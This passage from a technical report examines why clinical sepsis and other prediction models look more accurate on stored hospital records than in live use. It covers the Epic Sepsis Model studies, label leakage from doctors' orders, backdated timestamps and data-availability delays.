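| Death in hospital | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Stay of seven days or more | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.71 | 0.77 |

The comparison is rough, because the published models came from two hospitals with different patients. It may also understate what charges can reveal, since a patient admitted at 23:30 had only half an hour of them. Still, a model without physiological data performed almost as well as models that had it. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues conclude that a model should beat their figures before anyone claims that it can guide a doctor's decisions. They also point out that such a model could mislead if a doctor orders a test for a dangerous condition and the result is normal. The doctor may then rule the condition out, but the order would still keep the patient's score high.

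Whether an order counts as leakage depends on the model's purpose. The suspicions behind doctors' orders are useful to a manager estimating how many intensive-care beds the hospital will need tomorrow, but not to a doctor deciding whether to suspect sepsis.

Leakage can also distort what researchers infer from a model. In the Shanghai project, antibiotics were among the most influential features in the trees. Chen and colleagues suggest that the role of antibiotics in sepsis needs further study and cite evidence that unsuitable antibiotics can harm patients, but they warn against changing treatment based on the model. A simpler explanation is that doctors had already given antibiotics to the patients they thought were septic. Antibiotics are also part of how researchers usually apply Sepsis-3, so the feature overlaps with the label.

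### Patients with the wrong label

Leakage affects the features, but the labels can also contain errors. Suppose that 100 past patients had sepsis, and that doctors missed 40 of them, mostly elderly people without a fever. Because their records show no cultures or antibiotics, those 40 count as not having sepsis under Sepsis-3. A model fitted to these labels will underestimate the risk of sepsis in elderly patients without a fever, as the doctors did. Testing the model on similar records will not reveal the problem, because their labels contain the same error.

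Patients whom doctors treat early can also receive the wrong label. If a doctor treats an infection at its first signs and the patient's organs never fail, the organ-failure score does not rise and the label is 0. That patient's early readings may be identical to those of someone who later developed sepsis, so training reduces the weight of the early signs that would be most useful. Live alerts make this worse, because an alert that prompts a doctor to prevent sepsis is counted as a false alarm. If the hospital retrains its model on those records, the model will give such patients lower risk scores.

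Billing codes avoid the need for cultures, but hospital coders assign them after the patient has gone home, mainly so that the hospital can charge for the stay. A code for sepsis does not give the hour when it began, so developers must take the time from something else in the record. In *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Malcom reports Karandeep Singh's account of how Epic did this for ESM v1. Singh, a University of Michigan physician who helped evaluate the model, said Epic used all stays billed as sepsis and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. He objected that this trains a model to predict the sepsis that doctors notice, at the time they notice it. Coding also varies between hospitals and between departments of the same hospital.

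### The first Epic sepsis model

Epic developed ESM v1 on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. The model produces a score from 0 to 100 using the patient's age and other basic details, existing illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results, medicines and procedures. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

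An early evaluation was mildly favourable. Bennett, Russell and colleagues (2019), one of whom worked for Epic, studied 8,206 stays at five Colorado hospitals in *Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System*. They counted the 18% of stays with a billing code for sepsis as cases. The model's AUROC was 0.73, compared with 0.62 for the early warning score that the hospitals already used. At a threshold of 5, it caught 66% of cases, and 44% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. But scores reached that threshold late, at a median of seven hours after staff had first drawn blood for a lactate test. Bennett and colleagues note that the model did not run in emergency departments, which may explain part of the delay.

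Two years later, a much less favourable study drew national attention. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) examined 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, of which 2,552 (7%) involved sepsis. Patients counted as septic if they met surveillance criteria from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), or if they had a billing code for sepsis and showed two SIRS signs and a failing organ within six hours. The model's AUROC was 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83 in its information sheet.

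At a threshold of 6, within Epic's recommended range, the model flagged 6,971 stays (18%) but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases (67%). Only about 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis. Wong and colleagues also compared the alerts with doctors' unaided treatment. Among the sepsis cases that the model detected, 183 had not received antibiotics by three hours after onset, so an alert might have helped. Doctors gave timely antibiotics in 60% of the cases that the model missed, or about 1,000 patients.

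### Epic's reply

Epic disputed the study. In a statement quoted in TechTarget's *Data Questions Sepsis Prediction Models, Predictive Analytics*, the company said that doctors recognise many septic patients anyway and that the model is meant to find the harder cases, up to four hours earlier. It argued that the 183 patients were a success by that standard. It also said that the researchers had skipped the tuning that hospitals should do before using the model, and that customers could inspect the full formula. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* quotes Epic's objection that the threshold was too low for ordinary doctors and nurses. Epic said that a low threshold suits a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and that a higher one would have produced fewer false alarms.

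It is fair to cite the 183 patients, because alerts are valuable for cases that doctors would otherwise have treated late. But the model flagged 38 patients for each of these, and nobody knows how many of the 183 would have received earlier treatment if a doctor had seen the alert. The argument about the threshold is weaker. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but the model would have missed more than the 67% of cases it did miss, and changing the threshold cannot change the AUROC.

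According to Malcom, Singh said that he and Epic differed over what counts as sepsis and when it starts. He did not accuse Epic of miscalculating. He believes hospitals and patients need a definition based on more than billing codes.

### Accuracy before doctors suspect sepsis

A second Michigan team (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) investigated the timing directly in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*. They analysed ESM v1 scores from 77,582 stays, of which 3,766 (4.9%) involved sepsis. They defined sepsis by combining the CDC's criteria with SEP-1, which US Medicare uses to judge hospitals and which requires two SIRS signs and a failing organ. For each stay, they found the first order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, and treated it as a sign that staff suspected sepsis. In 84.8% of sepsis cases, such an order came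 before the patient met the definition. The most common first order was for a lactate test.

The researchers then took each patient's highest score and calculated the model's accuracy three times, leaving out more of the later scores each time:

| Scores included | AUROC | PPV | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Only scores before the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
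| Only scores before both the definition and the first order | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

The patients, the model and the definition are the same in each row, but moving the cut-off from discharge to the onset of sepsis changes the AUROC by 0.25. That is more than the gap between Epic's figures and those of Wong and colleagues, so much of that dispute could have come from the choice of scores to count, even if both sides had agreed on who had sepsis.

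An AUROC of 0.47 is no better than guessing. Jenna Wiens, the computer scientist who led the research, suspected that some of the model's data "encodes, perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion that the patient has sepsis" (University of Michigan, *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*, 2024). The results for individual orders fit this explanation. The AUROC was 0.61 when the researchers kept only scores from before any order for fluids, but 0.53 when they kept only those from before a blood culture, which doctors tend to order when they strongly suspect a serious infection. ESM v1's features also include antibiotics.

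Another possible explanation is that predicting sepsis earlier is harder for any model. At the time of the first order, the typical septic patient's record contained 22 laboratory and medication orders, compared with 79 when the patient met the definition of sepsis. To account for this, Kamran and colleagues grouped patients by the amount of data in their records. ESM v1 did worse before the first order in every group, although the difference was smaller in groups with more data.

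They also built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, basic details and past visits, but no orders. At the earlier cut-off, its AUROC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51, while that of ESM v1 fell by 0.15, from 0.62 to 0.47. Leakage from orders cannot explain the simple model's decline, because it did not use them. More than half of ESM v1's decline may therefore be due to the difficulty of the earlier task, and the rest to reliance on what doctors had ordered.

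The scoring method may also have lowered both models' results. A patient with no sepsis and no relevant orders could accumulate scores for the whole stay, typically three or four days, and the highest one was used. A septic patient's scores stopped at the first order, often within hours of admission. Patients with more scores have more chances of a high one, which could push the AUROC below 0.5. This weakens the claim that ESM v1 had no ability to find sepsis early, but the 0.87 still overstates how useful the model was, because most of it came from scores that arrived too late to help.

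Evidence from elsewhere also suggested that the alerts came late. EHRIntelligence reported on a 2023 evaluation that compared ESM v1 with a SIRS rule, in which clinicians had acted on a suspected infection a median of 68 to 145 minutes before the score crossed its higher thresholds. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) covered 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments in Houston. It used Sepsis-3 and dated onset to the two-point rise in the organ-failure score. The median lead time was 0 minutes, and half of the alerts for septic patients came after onset. Of the 7,183 patients flagged, 550 (7.6%) developed sepsis within the next six hours. The reported sensitivity for that period was 14.7%, but the calculation leaves out septic patients whose alerts came at other times, and the 550 patients were only 10% of all 5,433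 sepsis cases.

The alert was live in Houston throughout the study, so it may have prompted some doctors to order cultures and antibiotics. Since the label required both, the alert could have helped create the cases it was supposed to predict, which would make the model look better than it was. If prompt treatment also prevented some cases, that would make the model look worse. Ostermayer and colleagues had no group of patients without alerts, so they could not separate the two effects.

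University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a comparison of nine hospitals, covering more than 800,000 encounters, in which ESM v1 did worse where sepsis was more common. Becker's Hospital Review's *Accuracy of Epic's sepsis model faces scrutiny* reports that Epic replied to the 2024 Michigan study by pointing to hospitals that had reported fewer sepsis deaths while using the model. Epic had already released ESM v2, which each hospital trains on its own records.

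### One model under three definitions

The second model, ESM v2, has done better. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) tested it at Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals in the north-eastern United States. They trained it on about 250,000 of the group's own encounters from 2023, using Sepsis-3 as the label. In 2024 they ran it in silent mode on 198,494 new encounters, scoring every patient every 15 minutes. They then judged the same scores against three definitions: Sepsis-3, SEP-1, and the Adult Sepsis Event, the CDC's definition for tracking sepsis nationally.

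| Definition | What marks the onset | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC | PPV | Median lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | The earliest culture or antibiotic | 5,832 | 0.89 | 11.4% | 3.4 hours |
| SEP-1 | Two SIRS signs with a failing organ | 2,366 | 0.94 | 6.8% | 4.5 hours |
| Adult Sepsis Event | The earliest of a culture, an antibiotic or a failing organ | 3,881 | 0.85 | 5.9% | 1.4 hours |

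The same set of scores therefore gives an AUROC from 0.85 to 0.94 depending on the definition of sepsis, and the lead time more than triples between definitions. The model ranked patients best under SEP-1, although the hospitals had trained it on Sepsis-3, probably because SEP-1 depends on abnormal measurements, which the model uses directly as inputs. But the PPV was lower under SEP-1 than under Sepsis-3, because far fewer patients met SEP-1. Even under Sepsis-3, a threshold that caught 82% of cases flagged about one encounter in five, and nearly nine in ten of the flagged patients did not have sepsis. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reports similar results at four other health systems, with AUROCs from 0.82 to 0.92 and a low PPV.

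Dutta and colleagues then repeated the test on which ESM v1 had done poorly, removing every score that came after an order for blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics. The AUROC did not fall under Sepsis-3 or the Adult Sepsis Event, and fell only slightly under SEP-1. They concluded that ESM v2, unlike its predecessor, keeps its accuracy before doctors recognise sepsis.

Much of this contrast comes from how the two studies dated the onset of sepsis. The Michigan study dated it to when a patient met its criteria, which usually happened after the first order, so excluding scores after that order removed many of them. In the Mass General Brigham study, onset under Sepsis-3 was the first culture or antibiotic order. The main analysis had already excluded scores after onset, so excluding scores after those orders removed almost nothing more. The same is true of the Adult Sepsis Event, whose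 onset can be no later than those orders. Of the three definitions, only SEP-1 has an onset that does not depend on an order, and the AUROC fell only under that definition.

The patients also differed. The Michigan study covered admitted patients, whereas 68% of the encounters at Mass General Brigham were emergency visits that ended without admission. Only 0.3% of those visits involved sepsis under Sepsis-3, and many of the patients presumably had minor problems that any reasonable model would score low. Including them raises the AUROC without making the model better at the difficult cases. Among patients admitted through the emergency department, the AUROC under Sepsis-3 was 0.75 rather than 0.89.

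Even so, the results for ESM v2 are stronger than those for ESM v1. Sepsis-3 onset was dated to the first order for a culture or antibiotic, so the AUROC of 0.89 and the median lead time of 3.4 hours describe scores that preceded those orders. The improvement may come from local training, the use of decision trees, a label that dates sepsis to the first suspicion, or all three, and the study was not designed to separate their effects.

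However, cultures and antibiotics are not always the first sign that a doctor suspects sepsis. Lactate was the most common first order in the Michigan data, and when Dutta and colleagues kept only the scores from before the first lactate order, the AUROC under Sepsis-3 fell from 0.89 to 0.75. The drop could mean that ESM v2 also relies on doctors' suspicions at an earlier stage. It could also mean that the restriction removed many healthy patients who are easy to rank, perhaps because nobody ever ordered a lactate test for them. Another measure in the study suggests the second explanation is at least part of the reason, since it rises when a larger share of the patients have sepsis, and it went up from 0.24 to 0.38 at the same cut-off. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would have to compare scores from before and after the lactate order in the same group of patients.

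## From the bedside to the database: delay, backdating and the loss of accuracy in live use

Every test on stored data assumes that certain facts were available to the software at a given moment. But staff often enter a fact later than its recorded time, so a rule or model can seem to detect a problem sooner in stored data than it will on the ward.

### One breathing rate and its five times

A man recovering from surgery on an ordinary ward takes 18 breaths a minute at 22:00. At 02:10 his nurse counts 26 and calls the doctor on duty, who examines him and orders blood cultures at 02:40. The nurse gets back to a computer at 03:05 and types in the breathing rate. The form defaults to the current time, but the nurse changes it to 02:10. This is backdating, and it is good practice here because later readers can see when the man was breathing that fast.

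The reading now has five times:

1. At 02:10 the nurse measures it.
2. At 03:05 the nurse enters it.
3. At 03:06 the nurse saves the form, which files the value in the hospital's working database.
4. At 03:09 the warning software can read it. This is its availability time.
5. The following night, or some days later, the hospital copies it to a research warehouse, a separate database for analysis.

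The hospital's software recalculates two scores every 15 minutes. The first is NEWS2, which triggers an alert at 5 points. The man's other measurements give him 2 points all night, and a breathing rate of 26 adds 3, which brings him to the alert threshold. The second score comes from a record-trained model that adds 1.2 to its total when the breathing rate reaches 25. This raises the total from −3.5 to −2.3 and the estimated risk from 3% to 9%, above the model's alert threshold of 6%.

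A year later, a researcher replays the night using the data warehouse, which stores only one time for the reading, 02:10. At each quarter-hour, the replay uses every value dated up to that point.

| Time of score | Breathing rate, live | NEWS2, live | Model, live | Breathing rate, replay | NEWS2, replay | Model, replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 02:00 | 18 | 2 | 3% | 18 | 2 | 3% |
| 02:15 | 18 | 2 | 3% | 26 | 5 | 9% |
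| 03:00 | 18 | 2 | 3% | 26 | 5 | 9% |
| 03:15 | 26 | 5 | 9% | 26 | 5 | 9% |

Both alerts come at 02:15 in the replay and at 03:15 on the ward. The delay affects the rule as much as the model because both need the same reading, and improving the model's weights would not shorten it. Cultures are ordered at 02:40, so the replayed alerts come 25 minutes before the order and the real ones 35 minutes after it. Such delays may be longest when a patient is getting worse, because the nurse is then busiest at the bedside.

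The time between a clinician filing an entry and the system reading it depends on how the hospital connects its software. *Implementation and prospective performance evaluation of an intraoperative duration prediction model* describes a system that predicts how long an operation will last and used new entries about three minutes after clinicians made them. *Prospective validation and real-time implementation of an automated machine learning postoperative mortality* describes a system at the University of California, Los Angeles, that collected most of its data every six hours. If such a system had collected data at midnight and 06:00, the man's breathing rate would have reached it almost four hours after the nurse measured it. Monitors that send readings directly remove the wait for typing, but they have transmission delays.

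### How records misstate time

Albu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges and recommendations for Electronic Health Records data extraction and preparation*, list more than forty problems that researchers meet when they turn hospital records into training data. Several concern time. In one example, a nurse enters a wound observation at 10:13 and gives its time as 08:20, an estimate of when the visit took place. In another, a nurse finishes a task at 09:12 and records it at 11:31, and the software fills in the planned time of 08:00. The stored time is more than an hour before the nurse did the task and three and a half hours before any software could have used the record. A planned time can even be stored for a task that staff never carried out. Albu and colleagues suggest looking for columns in which many times fall exactly on the hour, since these may be planned times.

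Laboratory tests involve more steps. A doctor orders the test, the laboratory plans a collection time, a nurse takes the sample, and the laboratory issues a preliminary result and then a final one. Researchers usually receive the collection time and the time of the final result. For a blood culture, a replay that uses the collection time can give the model the final result more than a day early.

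Many databases also overwrite old values. If a laboratory corrects a result, the warehouse may keep only the corrected value and the time of the correction. The replay then has the wrong time for the first result and lacks the value that doctors first saw.

In *EHR2Trace*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built software that tracks when an event happened separately from when its record became available. They applied it to MIMIC-IV, a widely used public database of records from a Boston hospital. In a sample of 100 patients, 71% of the timestamped entries became available later than the event they described. For one patient, staff took blood for thyroid and vitamin B12 tests 40 hours after admission. The results reached the database at 48 hours, so a model making a prediction at 44 hours could not have used them.

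The effect of delay on accuracy can be modest. *EarlyDx* (2026) tests how well language models can list a patient's diagnoses from the data available when emergency staff decide to admit the patient. Its main test includes any scan or blood test done before that decision, even if the report came later. Excluding results that nobody could yet have read removed 19.3% of the radiology reports and 2.7% of the laboratory results. The model's F1 score, which combines the share of its diagnoses that are right with the share of true diagnoses it finds, fell from 0.546 to 0.512. Radiology reports were late more often, presumably because a radiologist has to study the images and write the report.

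### Scores that nobody could compute in time

Some data arrive too late to be useful. Perry, Hossain and Taylor (2018), in *Assessment of the Feasibility of automated, real-time clinical decision support*, asked whether software could have calculated two common scores before patients left the emergency department. Both are rule-based, and a doctor can add up either one in a minute. CURB-65 uses confusion, blood urea, breathing rate, blood pressure and age to rate the severity of pneumonia. HEART uses the patient's history, electrocardiogram (ECG), age, risk factors and troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases, to rate the danger to patients with chest pain.

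The researchers chose the two scores at random from the ten that emergency doctors looked up most often on a medical website. They then reviewed 145 charts for CURB-65 and 143 for HEART, from five emergency departments in one US hospital system. The database kept a dated copy of each chart every time someone changed it, so reviewers could see when each item first appeared. The table gives the median number of minutes before it appeared as coded data:

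| CURB-65 item | Minutes | HEART item | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breathing rate | 7 | Age | 10 |
| Blood pressure | 7 | Troponin | 88 |
| Age | 9 | Risk factors | 342 |
| Blood urea | 88 | History | 348 |
| Confusion | 383 | ECG | 354 |
| *Patient's departure* | *280* | *Patient's departure* | *248* |

Only 21% of patients had every CURB-65 item in the record as coded data before they left, and only 11% had every HEART item. The measurements and blood tests arrived in time. The late items were those a doctor had to judge and type in, and emergency doctors often finish their notes after the patient has gone.

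Perry and colleagues report that 67.8% of the HEART charts eventually contained every item as coded data, but that only 46.2% contained a coded ECG. These figures cannot both be correct, so the figures of 21% and 11% may be inaccurate too. The median times support the main finding without them, because the median entry time for confusion, or for the patient's history, was well over an hour after the median departure time.

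Software that reads free text would help with some items. The charts contained free text about the ECG after a median of 7 minutes, nearly six hours before the coded entry. However accurate the software, it would not help with confusion or the patient's history, because doctors recorded these in free text about as late as in coded form.

The same difficulty affects record-trained models that depend on a particular test. Epic's second sepsis model, ESM v2, gives unstable scores early in a visit if the patient has no complete blood count, a routine test that includes the white cell count. Epic therefore advises hospitals to disregard scores from the first hour if there is no blood count. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, the study of ESM v2 at four health systems, followed this advice. It excluded patients who met the definition of sepsis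 within that hour, before a blood count was available, because they had no usable score.

These patients made up 9.8% of sepsis cases at Emory Healthcare, 15.4% at Oregon Health & Science University, 20.0% at MetroHealth and 30.1% at the University of Michigan. The researchers point out that hospitals differ in how quickly they can take and analyse blood. The model's published accuracy covers only the remaining cases. At Michigan, the researchers set a threshold that caught 60% of the included cases. If the excluded cases count as missed, the figure falls to 42% of all sepsis cases (60% of 69.9%).

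A test of prediction can reasonably leave these patients out, because there is little time to predict anything when someone meets the definition within an hour of arrival. But a hospital that buys the model to find sepsis in its emergency department needs another method for these patients. A score such as NEWS2 can run on the first set of vital signs, which reached the record after about 7 minutes in the departments that Perry and colleagues studied.

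### Diagnoses dated to the start of the stay

Backdating does the most damage when it moves information from the end of a hospital stay to the start. Coders usually add diagnosis codes after discharge, and these codes often have no timestamp, so researchers may assign them the time of admission. The model's data for the first day can then include a diagnosis that doctors did not make until the ninth day.

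Yang and colleagues measured the effect in 131,007 MIMIC-IV patients who had stayed at least 72 hours. They trained logistic regression models to predict, six hours after admission, whether a patient would die in hospital or within about a day of leaving. About 3.2% of the patients died in that period. One model used only information available at six hours, and another also used all the diagnosis codes from the stay.

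| Training data | Test data | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Readable at six hours | Readable at six hours | 0.829 |
| Diagnoses backdated to admission | Diagnoses backdated to admission | 0.965 |
| Diagnoses backdated to admission | Readable at six hours | 0.642 |

A researcher who backdated the diagnoses in both sets of data would report an AUROC of 0.965. In live use, where the codes do not yet exist, the same model would reach about 0.642. It would perform much worse than the model trained on readable data because it had learned to depend on the missing codes. If "cardiac arrest" is on the list of diagnoses, for example, blood pressure adds little to the prediction, so the model learns to give it too little weight.

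Smaller errors in timing did much less harm. Yang and colleagues trained a third model on data that they had filtered by the time of each event, ignoring when its record became available. When they tested it on readable data, its AUROC was within 0.012 of the best model's. A blood result that arrives two hours late makes little difference to a prediction about death several days away. It would matter more for a sepsis alert, which may be useful only because it comes two hours before the doctor acts. The experiment also reconstructed live conditions from stored times, so it could not include faults that occur only in a working system.

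### Dividing the performance gap

To find those faults, researchers have to run a model on live data. The performance gap is the model's accuracy on stored data minus its accuracy in live use. In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Ötles, Oh and colleagues (2021) made an early attempt to measure the gap and divide it by cause. They note that earlier researchers had mostly blamed changes in patients and medical practice. They also examined how the data reach the model.

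The model predicts infection with *Clostridioides difficile*, a bacterium that causes severe diarrhoea and often spreads in hospitals. It is a logistic regression with 8,070 yes-or-no features, trained on 175,934 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital between 2013 and 2017. From July 2020 to June 2021 it ran in silent mode and scored every eligible patient once a day.

The hospital's research warehouse received most records between one day and one week after staff entered them, too late for a daily prediction. The team therefore built a second route that delivered data on medicines, vital signs and patients' locations in less than eight hours.

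A simple comparison of the 2019–20 warehouse data with the 2020–21 live data would mix two changes, because both the year and the route differ. So when the live year was over, Ötles and colleagues extracted the same patients again from the warehouse. If P is the model's accuracy, the gap then splits into two parts:

time shift = P(stored, 2019–20) − P(stored, 2020–21)

infrastructure shift = P(stored, 2020–21) − P(live, 2020–21)

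gap = time shift + infrastructure shift = P(stored, 2019–20) − P(live, 2020–21)

The middle term, P(stored, 2020–21), cancels when the two parts are added. Time shift compares different years through the same route, so it reflects changes in patients and care. Infrastructure shift compares the same patients through different routes, so it reflects late entries, later corrections and faults in the software that moves the data.

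| Data | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Stored, 2019–20 | 0.778 | 0.163 |
| Stored, 2020–21 | 0.783 | 0.186 |
| Live, 2020–21 | 0.767 | 0.189 |

For the AUROC, time shift is 0.778 − 0.783 = −0.005, so the model did slightly better in the later year. Infrastructure shift is 0.783 − 0.767 = 0.016. The total gap is −0.005 + 0.016 = 0.011, all of it from the infrastructure.

The result is different for the Brier score, where the change of year accounts for nearly all of the loss. This score is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome, counted as 1 for an infection and 0 for none. Lower is better, so the order of subtraction is reversed. Time shift is 0.186 − 0.163 = 0.023 and infrastructure shift is 0.189 − 0.186 = 0.003, for a total of 0.026 (0.025 from unrounded scores).

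The two results are compatible because the AUROC depends only on how patients are ranked, while the Brier score depends on the predicted risks themselves. If every patient's predicted risk rose by the same amount, the AUROC would stay the same but the Brier score would change. The scores were poor as probabilities from the start. Only 0.7% of patients in the live year became infected, so giving every patient a risk of 0.7% would have produced a Brier score of about 0.007. The researchers used each patient's highest score of the stay, which raises the predicted risks. The model could help a hospital decide whom to check first, but a doctor could not read its score as the patient's percentage risk of infection.

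The gap in AUROC is also uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval, −0.033 to 0.056, includes zero, so the live model may have been no worse. Only 157 patients in the first year and 188 in the second had the infection, too few to measure a difference of 0.011 reliably. The infrastructure shift was not statistically significant either. The interval for the gap in Brier score, 0.016 to 0.110, excludes zero.

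### What differed between the two routes

Comparing individual features is more informative because it does not depend on the number of infections. Of the 8,070 features, 77% differed between the two routes on at least one patient-day, and 20% differed on more than 1% of patient-days. To find out which differences affected the AUROC, Ötles and colleagues replaced one group of live features at a time with the warehouse version and recalculated it. They used the first half of the live year, when the AUROC was 0.769.

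| Features taken from the warehouse | AUROC | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Medicines from earlier stays | 0.787 | +0.018 |
| Medicines from the current stay | 0.774 | +0.005 |
| Locations in the hospital | 0.772 | +0.003 |
| Laboratory results | 0.768 | −0.001 |
| Vital signs | 0.766 | −0.003 |

The largest gain came from medicines that patients had taken in the previous 90 days. Although these records should have been settled, the live route had to combine warehouse tables with newer ones to cover the most recent days, and it relied on codes for the type of stay that staff could still change. Locations differed because the two routes processed the same information with different code, which programmers could fix. Late vital signs, the problem in the night-shift example, did not reduce accuracy here. A daily score for a slow-spreading infection depends less on the last few hours than a sepsis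 score does.

The live system also did not run on 10 of 356 days because of problems outside the team's control, including a fault in the feed of admissions and transfers. For 46 patients, the highest live score differed from the highest warehouse score by at least half of the full scale, and 41 of them had been in hospital for many of the days when the system was down. A replay of the warehouse data would not have revealed these outages, because the warehouse had the data for those days.

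The study covers one model at one hospital, with data from before and after the COVID-19 pandemic began. The hospital opened new wards and saw fewer patients on others, so the time shift may be unusual. The gap may therefore be a different size elsewhere, but other researchers can use the same method to break it down.

### Later tests on live data

A more recent British study found a difference large enough to change which system looked best. In *Development of a machine learning model to predict intensive care unit bed demand*, Hunter, Vaidya and colleagues (2026) trained two models based on decision trees to forecast how many intensive-care beds a London hospital trust would need after planned operations. The core model used 31 routine facts, such as the type of operation, its planned length and blood results. The full model used 38, including answers from the assessment before surgery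 and the destination staff had planned for the patient. They compared both models with the trust's existing method, which counts the intensive-care beds staff have requested.

They tested the three methods on 5,799 stored cases from 2023, then ran them in silent mode for three weeks in 2024, on 710 cases. The table shows the typical error in the number of beds forecast for the next day at each of the trust's three sites, with larger errors counting more heavily:

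| Site | Core model, stored | Full model, stored | Bed requests, stored | Core model, live | Full model, live | Bed requests, live |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.10 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 1.28 | 1.37 | 1.64 |
| B | 1.01 | 1.01 | 0.92 | 1.46 | 1.62 | 0.97 |
| C | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.39 | 0.76 | 0.96 | 1.16 |

On stored data, bed requests were the most accurate method at every site, and the full model did at least as well as the core model. In live use, the core model was more accurate than the full model at every site, and more accurate than the bed requests at sites A and C, which handle 72% of the operations. From the stored results alone, a manager would have kept the existing method and a developer would have chosen the full model.

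The likely reason is that staff filled in many forms late. Fields from the assessment and booking forms were 85% to 95% complete in the stored data, but only 45% to 55% complete when the live forecasts ran. Laboratory results and details of the operation were 90% to 95% complete in both. In the stored data, bed requests picked out 80% of the patients who went to intensive care, compared with 61% in the live data on the day before surgery. Some of the stored requests may record decisions staff made on the day of the operation, too late for a forecast to be useful.

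The live test lasted only three weeks, which gave Hunter and colleagues too few days to calculate confidence intervals for the bed forecasts. The patients had also changed, since 11.4% went to intensive care during the live test, compared with 16.5% in the stored one. Part of the reversal could be due to time shift. Extracting the same three weeks again from the stored records, as Ötles and colleagues did with their live year, would show how much of the reversal time shift explains.

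Other models lose little or no accuracy in live use. *Real time machine learning prediction of next generation sequencing test results* (Kim, Schwede and colleagues, 2025) tested a model at Stanford that predicts whether a genetic test for blood cancers will find a harmful mutation. The model was trained on 3,472 past orders from the research warehouse. In live use, each new order set off a silent alert that made the software collect the patient's data directly from the working database and calculate a prediction. The AUROC was 0.77 live and 0.76 on stored data.

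The accuracy held even though the live features did not match the stored ones exactly. During the study, an update to the record software changed the names of some medicines, and the laboratory added genes to the test. But the model's main inputs were age, earlier diagnoses and blood counts from the past two weeks, most of which were in the record long before the order. The genetic results took about three weeks to come back, so an hour's delay in the data hardly mattered. The live test was also small, with 100 cases planned, and the 95% confidence interval of 0.66 to 0.87 is wide enough to include a substantial loss of accuracy.

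Systems that read notes can lose accuracy too. *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* reports a three-month silent test of software that searches clinical notes for side effects of cancer treatment. The software processed 884 notes and did worse than on stored notes. The researchers attribute the drop to changes in how staff wrote notes and in the mix of patients, both of which are kinds of time shift. Extracting the same notes again would test whether the route of the data also contributed.

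None of these later studies concerns sepsis. Together with the infection model, they suggest that the gap depends on which inputs a model uses and how soon its alerts are needed. A model that relies on settled facts and whose alerts are not needed for days may lose almost no accuracy. The risk is greater for one that relies on forms, judgements or codes that staff enter late, or whose alerts are useful only within an hour or two.

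### Storing and using availability times

The most direct remedy is to store when each value became available, next to the time of the event. A replay can then use a value only if both times have passed. In the night-shift example, the replay would not use the breathing rate of 26 until 03:09 and would raise the alert at 03:15, as the live system did.

Many existing datasets do not allow this. When Yang and colleagues found no availability time for an entry, their software copied the time of the event and marked the entry as an assumption. It did this for 11.3% of entries with a time in MIMIC-IV, 51.0% in records from Johns Hopkins and 99.8% in records from the University of Colorado. A replay of the Colorado records would therefore depend almost entirely on guesses about when each entry became readable.

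For such data, Albu and colleagues recommend assuming that information arrived late. A researcher can date a nurse's entry to the end of the shift and a diagnosis code to the end of the stay. This prevents the model from using information that was not yet available, but it also hides some values that the live software would have had. The model may then look slightly worse on stored data than it really is, which is safer than looking better.

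Even recording two times for each value does not capture corrections. Ötles and colleagues argue that hospitals need a way to recover what the whole database contained at any past moment, and they cite a system that Netflix built to test its recommendations. Keeping every version of a record takes more storage, but the emergency charts that Perry and colleagues reviewed already kept every version.

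### Training on what was readable

Developers should also train the model on the data that it will have in use. They need both the time a sample was taken and the time its result was reported. If a nurse takes blood at 06:00 and the laboratory reports a high creatinine at 07:30, the model may use the result only from 07:30. But Albu and colleagues advise using the sample time when calculating the outcome, because the patient's kidneys were already failing at 06:00. A developer who used 07:30 for both would date the kidney failure too late and overstate the model's lead time by an hour and a half.

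Albu and colleagues also describe a test for hidden errors. The developer runs a complete past stay through the data-preparation software, then runs it again in steps, adding only the data that had arrived by the time of each prediction. Both runs should produce the same features for each prediction. If they differ, data from later in the stay has leaked into the earlier predictions.

Cleaning can also make training data differ from live data. If a researcher corrects typing errors in the training data by hand, the model learns from clean values but receives uncorrected ones on the ward. Albu and colleagues recommend making only those corrections that software can repeat automatically in live use.

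Another approach is to choose inputs that change less after staff enter them. Ötles and colleagues replaced orders for medicines with records of the doses patients received, because doctors often cancel or change orders. This adds some delay, since an order comes before the dose. Hunter and colleagues' core model gained its advantage similarly, by leaving out the forms that staff completed late.

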